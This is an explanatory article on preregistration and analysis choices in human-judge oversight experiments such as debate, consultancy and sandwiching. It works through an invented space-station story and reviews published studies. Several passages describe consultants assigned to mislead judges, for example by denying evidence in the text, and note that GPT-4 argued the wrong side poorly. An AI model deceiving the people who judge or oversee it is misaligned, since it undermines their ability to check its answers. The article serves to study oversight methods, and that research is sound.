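# Preregistration in experiments on human oversight of AI

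## Oversight experiments with human judges

An oversight experiment tests how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers come from an AI system that knows more than they do. The participant, or judge, receives a question they cannot settle alone, gets help from AI systems (or from people playing the part of AI systems), and reports which answer seems right, usually with a probability. Researchers use these experiments to compare ways of arranging the help, such as having two AI systems debate in front of the judge. To preregister a study, researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses and their plans for data collection and analysis before they see the data. Preregistration matters for oversight experiments because researchers make many choices in running them, and different choices can produce different findings from the same sessions.

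### Why judges need help, and why researchers need the answer key

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem, called scalable oversight, as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

How hard it is for a person to oversee an AI system depends on the task. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) distinguish three kinds of task. In the first, people can show the system what to do, for example by labelling photographs. In the second, people cannot demonstrate the task but can judge the result. Nobody can perform a backflip in a robot's body, for instance, but most people can recognise a good one. In the third, people cannot judge an answer even with an explanation, because the reasoning is too hard to follow or the flaw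 is too subtle to notice. An example would be a proof of several thousand pages in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, becomes unreliable when raters cannot tell true from false. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that such raters train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. More careful raters would only partly help. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list cognitive biases, missing domain knowledge and limits on how much a person can work out as separate reasons why people give wrong answers.

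Oversight methods are hard to test on the questions for which society would want them, because those questions have no independent source of truth and nobody can say whether the judge got the answer right. Irving and Askell therefore propose to start with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The judge also has to know less than the system, which was difficult to arrange in 2018, when most AI systems were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", as they put it, by giving the debaters information that the judge could not see.

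It is still unclear whether withholding a text from the judge is a good enough substitute for a real gap in ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object that future systems will probably also differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity, and that a judge who merely lacks a text is an artificial case. Their study also includes tasks in which the judge and debaters see the same material, though its judges are language models, not people. Michael and colleagues concede that it is unclear how their results would apply to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill. Hidden text has nevertheless become the usual set-up because it is easy to arrange and leaves no doubt about who knows more.

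### One question, three sessions

In an invented science fiction story of about 6,000 words, Petersen, who runs a remote space station, switches off its docking beacon. There are two possible answers to why he does this. Answer A is that the crew is infected and he wants to keep the supply ship away. Answer B is that the company is coming to seize the station and he wants to hide it. The story contains both the illness and the company, but a careful reader chooses A.

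Many of these studies take their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues took theirs from its hard subset, which contains questions that most annotators with 45 seconds of access to the story got wrong and all annotators with unlimited time got right. The debate and consultancy sessions described below follow Michael and colleagues' rules.

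In a **debate**, the judge sees the question and the two answers but not the story. The judge first states a probability for each answer, which will be close to 50/50 because there is no reason yet to prefer either. Two debaters who have read the whole story are randomly assigned to defend A or B, and each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotations. The platform highlights the quotations, so the judge knows they are genuine even if the rest of the statement is false. Here, the debater for A quotes the medical log, and the debater for B quotes Petersen cursing the company.

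The judge reads both statements only once both are in, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would give them away. The judge then comments or asks questions, states new probabilities, and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round. The score at the end is

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and finishes at 80% for A scores −0.42. Had B been correct, the same report would have scored −2.42. Perfect certainty in the right answer, without any continuation, scores zero, and a judge who declares 50/50 at the outset scores −1. The formula is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Each debater is out to maximise log₂ of the probability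 the judge gives to their side. Judges earn an hourly wage regardless of score, and a leaderboard ranks them by their average.

Kenton and colleagues instead fix debates at three rounds by default and do not let the judge ask questions.

**Consultancy** removes one of the debaters. A single consultant has read the story, and a coin flip decides whether they must argue for A or for B. The judge knows this. To keep the amount of text per round equal, the consultant may write 1,500 characters and quote 500. Everything else, including the judge's probabilities and the scoring, stays the same. Suppose the coin lands on B. The consultant quotes the threats from the company and leaves out the medical log. If the judge asks whether anyone on the station is ill, the consultant can reply that the story contains nothing of the kind, and nobody is there to contradict them. (Michael and colleagues' participants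 discussed precisely this tactic in their feedback sessions.)

Michael and colleagues used the coin flip because they meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be trying to mislead them. But the flip also means that a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time, and Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline for that reason. They also test open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chooses. A judge who always trusts the consultant is then right as often as the model is, which for a good model is far more than half the time. The claim "debate beats consultancy" therefore means something different depending on which version the researchers ran, and open consultancy will usually be harder to beat.

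In a **sandwiching** experiment, a person answers questions with help from an unreliable model. In the Petersen example, a participant gets too little time to read the story properly but can chat with a model that has the full text and makes mistakes. The researchers don't tell the model which side to take. The participant asks about the beacon, checks what they can against the pages in front of them, and picks A or B. They may also state how confident they are. The researchers then compare this choice with the answer key or with the answers of people who had time to read the whole story. The score is usually the share of correct answers, and the comparison of interest is between participants with the model, similar participants without it, and the model alone. Bowman and colleagues made this comparison with time-limited QuALITY questions and with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.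 If participants with the model do no better than the model alone, their supervision has not improved on its accuracy.

The labels overlap somewhat because sandwiching describes how researchers check the outcome, while debate and consultancy describe what happens in front of the judge. Michael and colleagues describe their debate study as a variant of sandwiching, and Kenton and colleagues liken the chat in Bowman and colleagues' study to open consultancy.

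### Where the design came from

Irving and colleagues conceived debate as a way to train AI systems. In this zero-sum game, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they called whether this is true in any given setting an empirical question. In the training game, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if honesty wins against every liar, an agent trained to win would become honest. Later studies with assigned sides keep this feature.

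In the first experiment, which involved no people, agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that served as judge. On a prototype website for human players, two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but the site was used only informally.

A year later Irving and Askell argued that research on human judges should not wait for machines that could debate in ordinary language. People could play the debaters instead, which would make the research a social science experiment. They listed what a suitable task needs. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. The length limit must be too short for a complete proof. Tone and timing should not reveal who is lying, and there must be enough questions, judges and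 debaters for statistical significance. Long stories whose text is hidden from the judge meet most of these conditions, which partly explains why they are used so often.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra then proposed sandwiching in 2021. According to Kenton and colleagues, Bowman and colleagues later defined it more formally as a setup in which a weaker group of people uses a model to match the performance of a stronger group. The name refers to the model's own ability, which lies between those of the two groups. Real models could now replace human stand-ins, and in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models argued in front of human judges over the same kind of hidden stories.

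### From the session log to "debate beats consultancy"

At the end of data collection a research team has a log. For every session it holds the question, the assigned sides, the transcript, the identity of the judge and the probabilities after each turn. The log does not contain the sentence "debate beats consultancy". To get there, someone has to decide:

1. what counts as success (a probability above 50% on the right answer, the average probability, or the score with its penalty for long sessions), and what to do with a judge who ends on exactly 50%;
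2. whether to use the final judgment or the one after a fixed number of rounds;
3. whether one observation is a judgment, a judge, a question or a story;
4. which baseline debate has to beat: assigned consultancy, open consultancy or a judge without help;
5. which judges to leave out, for example for inattention or suspicious speed;
6. which sessions to leave out, such as pilots, practice rounds and sessions that someone abandoned;
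7. which questions to drop because the answer key looks wrong or arguable;
8. whether to pool sessions with different models or prompts;
9. which statistical test to run, and whether to adjust for differences between judges;
10. when to stop collecting data.

Most of these decisions have more than one defensible answer. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among those answers after seeing the data. With only two options per item, the list allows 1,024 analyses of one log. Many will agree, particularly if the true difference is large, but all of them are unlikely to.

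A single choice in the item on success can greatly change how a judgment is evaluated. A judge in the Petersen debate might continue twice and finish at 55% for A. Measured by accuracy, this judgment is correct and counts as much as one at 95%, but under the scoring rule it earns −0.96, hardly better than declaring 50/50 at the start.

The other items also arise in practice. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added AI debaters in July, while participants joined and left. They ran several debates on some questions. In surveys after each session, their debaters rated the official answer as fully arguable 10% of the time. Michael and colleagues report all of this and check whether their main comparison holds after adjusting for who was judging. Another team could reasonably have analyzed the same log differently.

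Many of these choices matter more because oversight experiments with people are not very large. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, six of them members of the research team, and collected 413 sessions across four conditions, including 154 debates and 96 consultancies between humans. The work took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Each participant could judge only one question per story, because someone who has learned what happens in a story can no longer judge other questions about it. In a group of 96 sessions, each judgment changes the result by about one percentage point, so an exclusion rule that sounds harmless and affects ten sessions can shift it noticeably.

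Preregistration matters in these experiments because their results may affect how models are trained. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate could become a step in training, alongside RLHF or in its place, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models trained this way. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that appear to show a method works when it does not. A developer who trusted such a result would train models on verdicts that reward the more persuasive answer, whether or not it is correct, and might have no other check in place.

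Researchers who preregister a study answer the ten questions above before collecting any data. For a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan at that stage and accepts the article in principle, whatever the results turn out to be. An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers fixed it in advance to test a hypothesis, and exploratory if they chose it after looking at the data. If the plan for the Petersen study defines success as a final probability above 50% on the right answer, a comparison of debate and consultancy by that rule is confirmatory. If someone then notices that judges do worse on stories with an unreliable narrator, that finding is exploratory. It may well be true, but testing it requires new sessions.

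## How preregistration and registered reports limit false positives

A false positive is a finding of a difference that does not exist. In the Petersen study, it would be the claim that judges do better in debate than in consultancy when the two formats work equally well. Researchers usually guard against false positives with a significance test. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they observed if there were no real difference, and call the result significant when p is below 5%. When there is no real difference, a team that chooses one test before seeing the data will get a false positive 5% of the time. That rate holds only if the team would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

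### How the 5% grows

If researchers run several tests, the 5% applies to each of them. Say there is no real difference anywhere. One test correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95, and *k* independent tests all find nothing with probability 0.95ᵏ. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which comes to 23% for five tests and 40% for ten.

Tests on the same sessions are rarely independent. Judges who pick the right answer also tend to give it a high probability, so a lucky batch of judges raises both accuracy and average probability. A second test therefore adds less to the false positive rate than the formula implies. The rate stays at 5% if the two measures always agree and rises to 9.75% if they are unrelated, and most real pairs fall in between. The same applies to the 1,024 possible analyses of one session log. If they were independent, at least one false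 positive would be practically certain. Because they share data, the true probability is lower, but calculating it requires knowing how far the analyses overlap.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated false-positive rates by simulation. They generated 15,000 samples in which the groups did not really differ, so every significant result was a false positive. The basic design had two groups of 20 observations. The researchers then made choices that psychologists commonly make and counted the samples in which at least one analysis was significant.

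| Choice left open | False positives at the 5% threshold | False positives at the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5), or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Running three conditions and dropping one, or not | 12.6% | 2.8% |
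| The first two choices together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The top row involves three tests, which would produce a false positive rate of 14% if they were independent. None of the four choices looks alarming alone, but a researcher who is free to make all of them is more likely than not to find an effect where there is none. Even with a stricter significance threshold of 1%, the combined rate is still four times what most researchers accept. Simmons and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low because they had left out other common choices, such as which participants to exclude and whether to count early data as a pilot.

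Suppose researchers test 100 new oversight protocols, 20 of which really help, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. With a false positive rate of 5%, they get 16 true findings and 4 false ones. With a rate of 61%, they get about 49 false ones. Even if flexibility also helped them detect all 20 useful protocols, more than two thirds of the apparent successes would be false positives.

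Simmons and colleagues also produced an impossible finding with real participants. In their short write-up, 20 students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by their birth dates (p = 0.040). In the full write-up, they disclosed that they had tested 34 students, dropped a third song, recorded a dozen measures and looked at the results after roughly every ten participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

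### A single test can have the same problem

Running only one test does not guarantee a 5% false positive rate, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*, though researchers often offer it as a defense against such criticism. A p-value refers to imagined repetitions of the study, so it depends on what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. If they would have chosen another test for other data, the 5% rate no longer holds.

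Suppose the Petersen team plots its results before testing anything, and debate seems to be ahead on accuracy but not on average probability. The team tests accuracy because readers understand it more easily. If the gap had appeared in the probabilities instead, the team would have tested those because they carry more information. Both reasons are good, and nobody on the team feels they have cheated, but the risk of a false positive is about the same as if the team had run both tests and reported the better one.

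Gelman and Loken give an example from two papers on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One team studied the colour of women's clothes and compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. The other studied voting and compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, leaving out the rest. Both teams could defend their choice, and both found a significant result. Gelman and Loken point out that neither team had registered its choice, so a reader cannot rule out that the data influenced it. They do not accuse either team of trying out different windows.

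During the replication crisis of the 2010s, psychologists began to find out how many published results were unreliable. In 2011 Daryl Bem reported experiments in which students seemed to foresee where an erotic picture would appear on a screen. He had used methods that his field accepted, but other researchers failed to replicate the result. In 2015 *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* reported the Open Science Collaboration's attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals, using publicly registered plans. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one in the same direction (35 of 97, where the team would have expected about 89 if every original effect had been real and accurately measured). The average effect in the replications was half as large as in the originals. A failed replication doesn't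 prove that the original was a false positive, since the new study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 55% of 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 replicated, or 49% when counted by paper. These rates are somewhat higher, but the claims came from 54 journals in a wider range of fields, so the difference does not show that psychology has improved.

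### What a registration contains and what its date proves

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as a way to deal with flexibility. They rejected correcting for it afterwards with a stricter threshold for each additional test, because nobody knows how many choices contributed to a given result. Under their proposal, authors would decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every measure and condition, and show the results with and without exclusions and adjustments. Preregistration goes further by putting the whole plan on record in advance.

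A registration for the Petersen study would be written roughly in this order:

1. The hypothesis, with its direction and the comparison it refers to. "Debate helps judges" is too loose. "Judges choose the right answer more often in debate than in assigned consultancy" is something the data can contradict.
2. The design, including how the team assigns judges and questions to conditions and what each judge gets to see.
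3. The number of sessions and the rule for ending data collection.
4. The primary outcome, with exact instructions for computing it from the session log. The team lists other measures separately as secondary.
5. The rules for leaving out judges, sessions or questions, and for handling missing data.
6. The statistical test, the unit of analysis, the threshold, and the results that would count against the hypothesis.
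7. What has already happened. If the team has run a pilot or seen any of the data, it states this here.

The researchers then upload the document to a registry such as the Open Science Framework. The registry keeps a dated copy that they can't alter. If they later change the plan, they file a new version and report the change as a deviation.

A plan can contain all these headings and still leave most choices open. For example, "We will exclude inattentive judges and compare performance with an appropriate test" would let the team make nearly all its decisions after seeing the data. The team can check for this by giving the plan and the log to an outsider. If two outsiders could follow the plan faithfully and get different headline numbers, it still allows analytic flexibility.

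A preregistration's time stamp shows that the plan existed in that form on that day. Readers can compare the plan with the article to see whether the team switched the primary outcome or changed an exclusion rule. But the time stamp doesn't show whether the team had already collected the data or looked at half of it, or whether it filed several plans and later mentioned only the one that worked. Dated session logs would help readers check when the data were collected, provided the team publishes them and nobody has tampered with them. Unreported plans are harder to detect, particularly while registrations remain private.

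Even an honest and precise registration has no effect if nobody reads it. The registry does not check whether the article follows the plan, so reviewers and readers have to, and they may not have the time.

### The two stages of a registered report

With a registered report, this checking becomes part of peer review, which the journal splits into two stages.

At stage 1, before data collection, the researchers submit their introduction, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the design can answer it. They can ask for more judges, a stronger baseline or a clearer exclusion rule. In ordinary peer review, such advice comes too late because the sessions are over. Once the reviewers are satisfied with the plan, the journal accepts the article in principle, on the condition that the researchers carry out the plan properly.

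The researchers then collect the data and submit the complete article at stage 2. The reviewers compare it with the accepted plan, check the reasons for any deviations and decide whether the conclusions follow from the data. They cannot reject the article on the grounds that debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers can add exploratory analyses as long as they label them as such.

The early promise to publish also counters publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more easily than negative ones. Suppose 100 teams each test a useless oversight protocol, and all of them preregister and follow their plans. About five will find a significant benefit by chance. If journals publish those five while the other 95 teams abandon their manuscripts, readers will see five preregistered successes and no failures. Preregistration keeps the false positive rate at 5%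 in each study but doesn't affect which studies get published. If the teams had submitted registered reports, the journals would have accepted all 100 before anyone knew the results, and the five chance findings would appear alongside 95 failures. *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021) credits the format with both combating publication bias and separating planned from unplanned research.

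In principle, someone could also find unpublished studies by searching a public registry for plans that never led to an article. This takes considerable effort and doesn't show what the results were. A team can still withdraw a registered report after an unwelcome result, though it then gives up a guaranteed publication.

### The evidence so far

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. A success rate of 96% is hard to believe in a field where many studies are too small to detect the effects they look for. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that the gap arises because registered reports have less publication bias, less error inflation, or both.

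It may not be the whole explanation, because researchers chose their own format. Those who doubt a hypothesis have more reason to choose a format that guarantees publication of a negative result. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with early acceptance, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the fixed plan.

Another team of psychologists tried to isolate the effect of the plan by comparing 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics, leaving out registered reports. The team had predicted that preregistered studies would report fewer positive results, but the shares were practically the same, at 69% for preregistered studies and 68% for unregistered ones. Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36, expressed as correlations), but the difference was not significant. The team concluded that it had no robust evidence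 that preregistration prevents selective analysis. Supporters of preregistration sometimes cite the comparison, which also found that preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), more often included a calculation of the required sample size (55% against 23%) and attracted more citations.

This does not show that preregistration fails, either. Larger studies detect more real effects, which could hide a drop in false positives, although adjusting for sample size made no difference here. The researchers also had to count results differently for the two groups. For preregistered studies they counted the result for each registered hypothesis, while for the others they counted nearly everything in the results section except checks and openly exploratory tests. Their counting method probably explains much of the gap between their 68% for ordinary studies and the 96% that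 Scheel and colleagues found by counting only first hypotheses. It also makes it unsafe to attribute the difference between the 69% for preregistered studies and the 44% for registered reports to publication bias.

The same team handled a deviation from its registered plan well. It had registered a comparison that included predictions of no effect, but later realised that its counting method did not suit those predictions. It excluded them, explained why, and also reported the registered analysis, which gave almost the same result.

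Aline Claesen and colleagues compared published psychology articles with their registered plans and found deviations that the articles did not disclose. A reader who sees a preregistration badge and doesn't check the plan will then wrongly assume that an analysis is confirmatory. Undisclosed deviations might also help explain why preregistered studies report as many positive results as other studies, though nobody has shown that they do.

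In an embarrassing case for leading advocates of preregistration, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a 2023 article by Protzko and colleagues in September 2024. The article had reported that new findings in the social and behavioural sciences could be highly replicable, and attributed this partly to rigorous methods, including preregistration. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reproduces part of the retraction notice. The editors objected to the "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the article had said these were preregistered. They also found that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

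Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, writes that the article switched between pilot studies and later confirmatory studies when it referred to the original discoveries, and that she could find registrations for only a handful of the pilots. She reviewed the article for the journal's investigation, which a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer had prompted, and she is openly critical of the authors, one of whom directed the Center for Open Science. Comments under her post suggest that the authors contest some of the objections.

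The case shows that calling a project "preregistered" guarantees little, since it can have registrations for some of its studies and none for the claim in its title. But the critics could establish the mismatch because the project's files were public. With an ordinary article, they would have had nothing to compare the claims with.

### Objections and replies

Aba Szollosi and colleagues object that preregistration does not repair weak theory. A team can fix every detail of a study in advance, but if no theory supports the hypothesis, the result will explain little. In oversight research, a team might register the hypothesis that debate beats consultancy, test it on stories where one well-chosen quotation settles each question, and correctly confirm it. The finding would be true of those stories, but without an account of why debate helped, nobody could tell whether to expect the same in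 mathematics, where there is no hidden passage to quote.

Daniël Lakens, one of Scheel's co-authors, defends preregistration on the narrower grounds that it helps readers identify severe tests. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A false claim passes a single fixed test at the 5% threshold one time in twenty, but about twelve times in twenty when researchers use all four of the choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated. The published p-value may be the same in both cases. On this view, preregistration lets readers judge how severe a test was but does not make the test severe. That is a sound reply, but it concedes much of the objection, since researchers can severely test a trivial or badly reasoned prediction.

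A commenter on Jessica's post similarly argues that preregistration cannot make bad science good, but should make sloppy studies less attractive because it makes it harder to get apparently strong results from them. This depends on people checking the plans. Jessica became more sceptical after the investigation. She does not object to researchers who find preregistration useful, but warns them not to expect it to make their results solid.

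Critics also complain that preregistered plans can be vague, and many are. In a registered report, a reviewer at stage 1 can send a vague plan back. Plain preregistration has no such review, but a reader who opens the plan can see that it is vague and discount the result. A reader who doesn't open it is worse off than with no registration at all, because the label suggests protection that a vague plan doesn't provide.

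Researchers can also write the plan after seeing the data. A time stamp can't rule this out, but a team that declares in its registration that it has not seen any data would have to lie. Simmons and colleagues argued that disclosure rules have this effect too, turning a convenient omission into a demonstrably false statement, which is far more dangerous for a career. Much analytic flexibility comes from people who sincerely persuade themselves that the analysis that worked was the right one all along, and most of them will not be willing to lie about dates. Registered reports make backdating even harder. If a reviewer at stage 1 asks for a different baseline or 50 more judges, a team that has secretly finished its sessions will struggle to comply.

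A preregistered plan can still be a bad one. The team may have chosen a primary outcome that misses the effect or a test that does not suit the data, and preregistration does not show whether another reasonable analysis would have reached a different conclusion. Researchers can study that separately. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. An oversight team could do this on a small scale by registering one primary analysis and a few alternatives and promising to report them all, so that readers would know if debate won in only one of them.

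Working researchers' main objection to preregistration is probably that they learn by looking at data. Gelman and Loken, who did much to explain the problem, write that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because their most important hypotheses came from the data. They often analyse elections and opinion polls that they already know well, and they can't hold a new election to test a hypothesis. For such work, they recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of selecting the significant ones. Where new data are easy to get, as in much of psychology, they suggest following an open-ended first study with a preregistered replication.

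Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and statistically significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. They could have published it, but first they repeated the study with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. The new study had an over 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but it found no significant relationship (p = 0.59).

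A second round like this is a lot of work for an oversight team: Michael and colleagues spent nearly a year on their 413 sessions. When models replace the human judges, a second round takes almost no effort, but a team could just as easily run a first round in secret before registering its plan.

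## Accuracy as the main outcome: definition, baseline and unit of analysis

Oversight researchers usually report judge accuracy, the share of questions that judges get right, as their main result. If the Petersen team registers it as the primary outcome, the team still has to decide which judgments count as correct, choose the baseline that debate has to beat, and determine how many independent observations the log contains.

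### What counts as accurate

The simplest measure is final accuracy, the share of sessions in which the judge ends by giving the right answer a probability above 50%. Someone who acted on the judges' verdicts would be right that often. To interpret final accuracy, readers need to know what guessing and perfect judging would score. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses is right half the time, and mistakes in the answer key keep even a perfect judge below 100%. Michael and colleagues estimated the maximum for their questions at about 92.5%, based on how often their debaters thought the official answer was wrong or arguable. Judges of their human debates reached 84%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to that maximum.

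Researchers can measure how much a session helped by subtracting the accuracy of judges' first answers from that of their final answers. With hidden stories this adds almost nothing, because judges start close to 50/50 (between 45% and 55% in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates). It matters more in subjects where judges already know something. If judges start at 70% on medical questions and finish at 75%, the session has helped them only a little, though the final figure looks respectable. But asking for a first answer can change the result. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to commit to a decision before seeing it. A team that asks for a first answer in one condition should therefore ask for it in all of them.

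Neither measure shows whether judges catch the model's mistakes. If a model is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75% without catching any of its mistakes. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people check whether single sentences from the Gemini chatbot were factually accurate, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. They looked closely at the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. When it was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time, against 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate. People who saw only search results and quotations did better than people without help when the fact-checker was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64%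 against 61.5%).

A preregistration that measures accuracy on questions the model gets wrong has to define when the model counts as wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues sorted questions by the answer a model had given before the experiment. In 72 conversations, participants chose the right answer although the model's earlier answer had been wrong. But in 20 of those, the model had argued for the right answer during the session, so participants had no mistake to catch.

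Some judges end on exactly 50%. Recchia and colleagues counted such answers as wrong in their first experiment and as half right in their second, while Jain and colleagues marked "Can't confidently assess" as incorrect. The rule sounds like a technicality, but it can reverse a result. Here is an invented outcome for 100 debates and 100 consultancies:

| How the team counts a final 50% | Debate (80 right, 12 wrong, 8 undecided) | Consultancy (72 right, 8 wrong, 20 undecided) |
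|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 80% | 72% |
| As half right | 84% | 82% |
| Not at all | 87% | 90% |

Counting indecision as wrong makes sense if someone needs a verdict. Half credit gives the accuracy expected if undecided judges guessed at random. Leaving out undecided sessions shows how reliable a verdict is when judges reach one, but it also favors a protocol that leaves judges undecided on hard questions. Scoring the judges' probabilities directly, as Michael and colleagues' formula does, avoids the cut-off at 50%.

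### What debate has to beat

An accuracy of 84% in debate is 34 percentage points higher than guessing and 10 points higher than the 74% that Michael and colleagues found for assigned consultancy. If a model answers 90% of the same questions correctly on its own, that accuracy is also six points lower than accepting the model's answers would give.

A comparison with unaided judges shows whether help improves accuracy. It almost certainly will when the judges are asked about a story they can't read. In other subjects, the team has to specify what unaided judges may use, because a search engine is also help. Recchia and colleagues separately recruited ten people who had only web search. These ten got 73% right, practically the same as people who had also seen a model's answer.

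Assigned consultancy is the right comparison for testing whether an opponent protects judges from an expert who may be lying. Michael and colleagues' dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, judges' overall accuracy of 74% combines 60% with dishonest consultants and about 88% with honest ones. If three quarters had been honest and judges had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been 81%, and most of debate's lead would have disappeared. The pattern was reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges could tell.

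Comparing a protocol with open consultancy shows whether the protocol improves on hearing the model's own opinion. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public study with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a protocol had outperformed open consultancy.

The model's accuracy without the judge is the baseline for deciding whether the judge contributes anything. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to a model, but the model alone was right on 75%. Such results are common. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The registration should also say how the team will question the model. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checker 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict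 among the properly formatted answers, a baseline that will usually be harder to beat than a single reply.

A team can report several baselines but should name one as decisive. If the concern is a model that deceives its users, assigned consultancy is a reasonable choice. If the concern is a model that is usually right and sometimes mistaken, open consultancy is the better test, because knowing that debate beat assigned consultancy would help little in deciding whether to use debate.

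### Beating both the people and the model

Bowman and colleagues had two groups of five people answer 100 questions each, one group on MMLU exam questions and the other on QuALITY stories with five minutes per question. They reported that people who could chat with a model beat two baselines: they were about 10 points more accurate than the model alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they were without it.

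These figures exclude one person from each group who did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design needs participants who know less than the model. Including them would have raised unaided accuracy to about 62% and 57%, so the baseline depends noticeably on one person per group.

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped participants. Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and found that, on MMLU, people who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, which fits poorly with that explanation. The same pattern appeared in a replication. They suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

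A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can beat both baselines without ever spotting a mistake. Suppose they know the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions. If they work alone and guess the others, they get 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% right. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. By copying the model instead of guessing, the person gets 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. Their 14-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions they knew and the model got wrong. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, so the gain would shrink just when oversight became more important.

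The reanalysis is exploratory, as Recchia and colleagues say. The replication makes a chance finding less likely, but it can't exclude question difficulty as the explanation, since people probably talk longer about hard questions and get them wrong more often. Recchia and colleagues also note that the pattern does not explain the QuALITY result, where people and the model may have contributed different skills.

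A new study could test the idea properly by recording each person's first answer and confidence. The team would then calculate from the log the score each person would have got by keeping the answers they were sure of and copying the model on the rest. If their final answers beat that score, they did more than defer to the model when unsure. The plan would need to define "sure" in advance, because the team could otherwise pick the confidence cutoff that gives this rule a low score.

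### 84% against 74%

A team that has settled its definition of accuracy and its baseline can still miscount its observations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judges were human in all four conditions, and GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in two of them.

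| Who argued | Judges right in debate | Judges right in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
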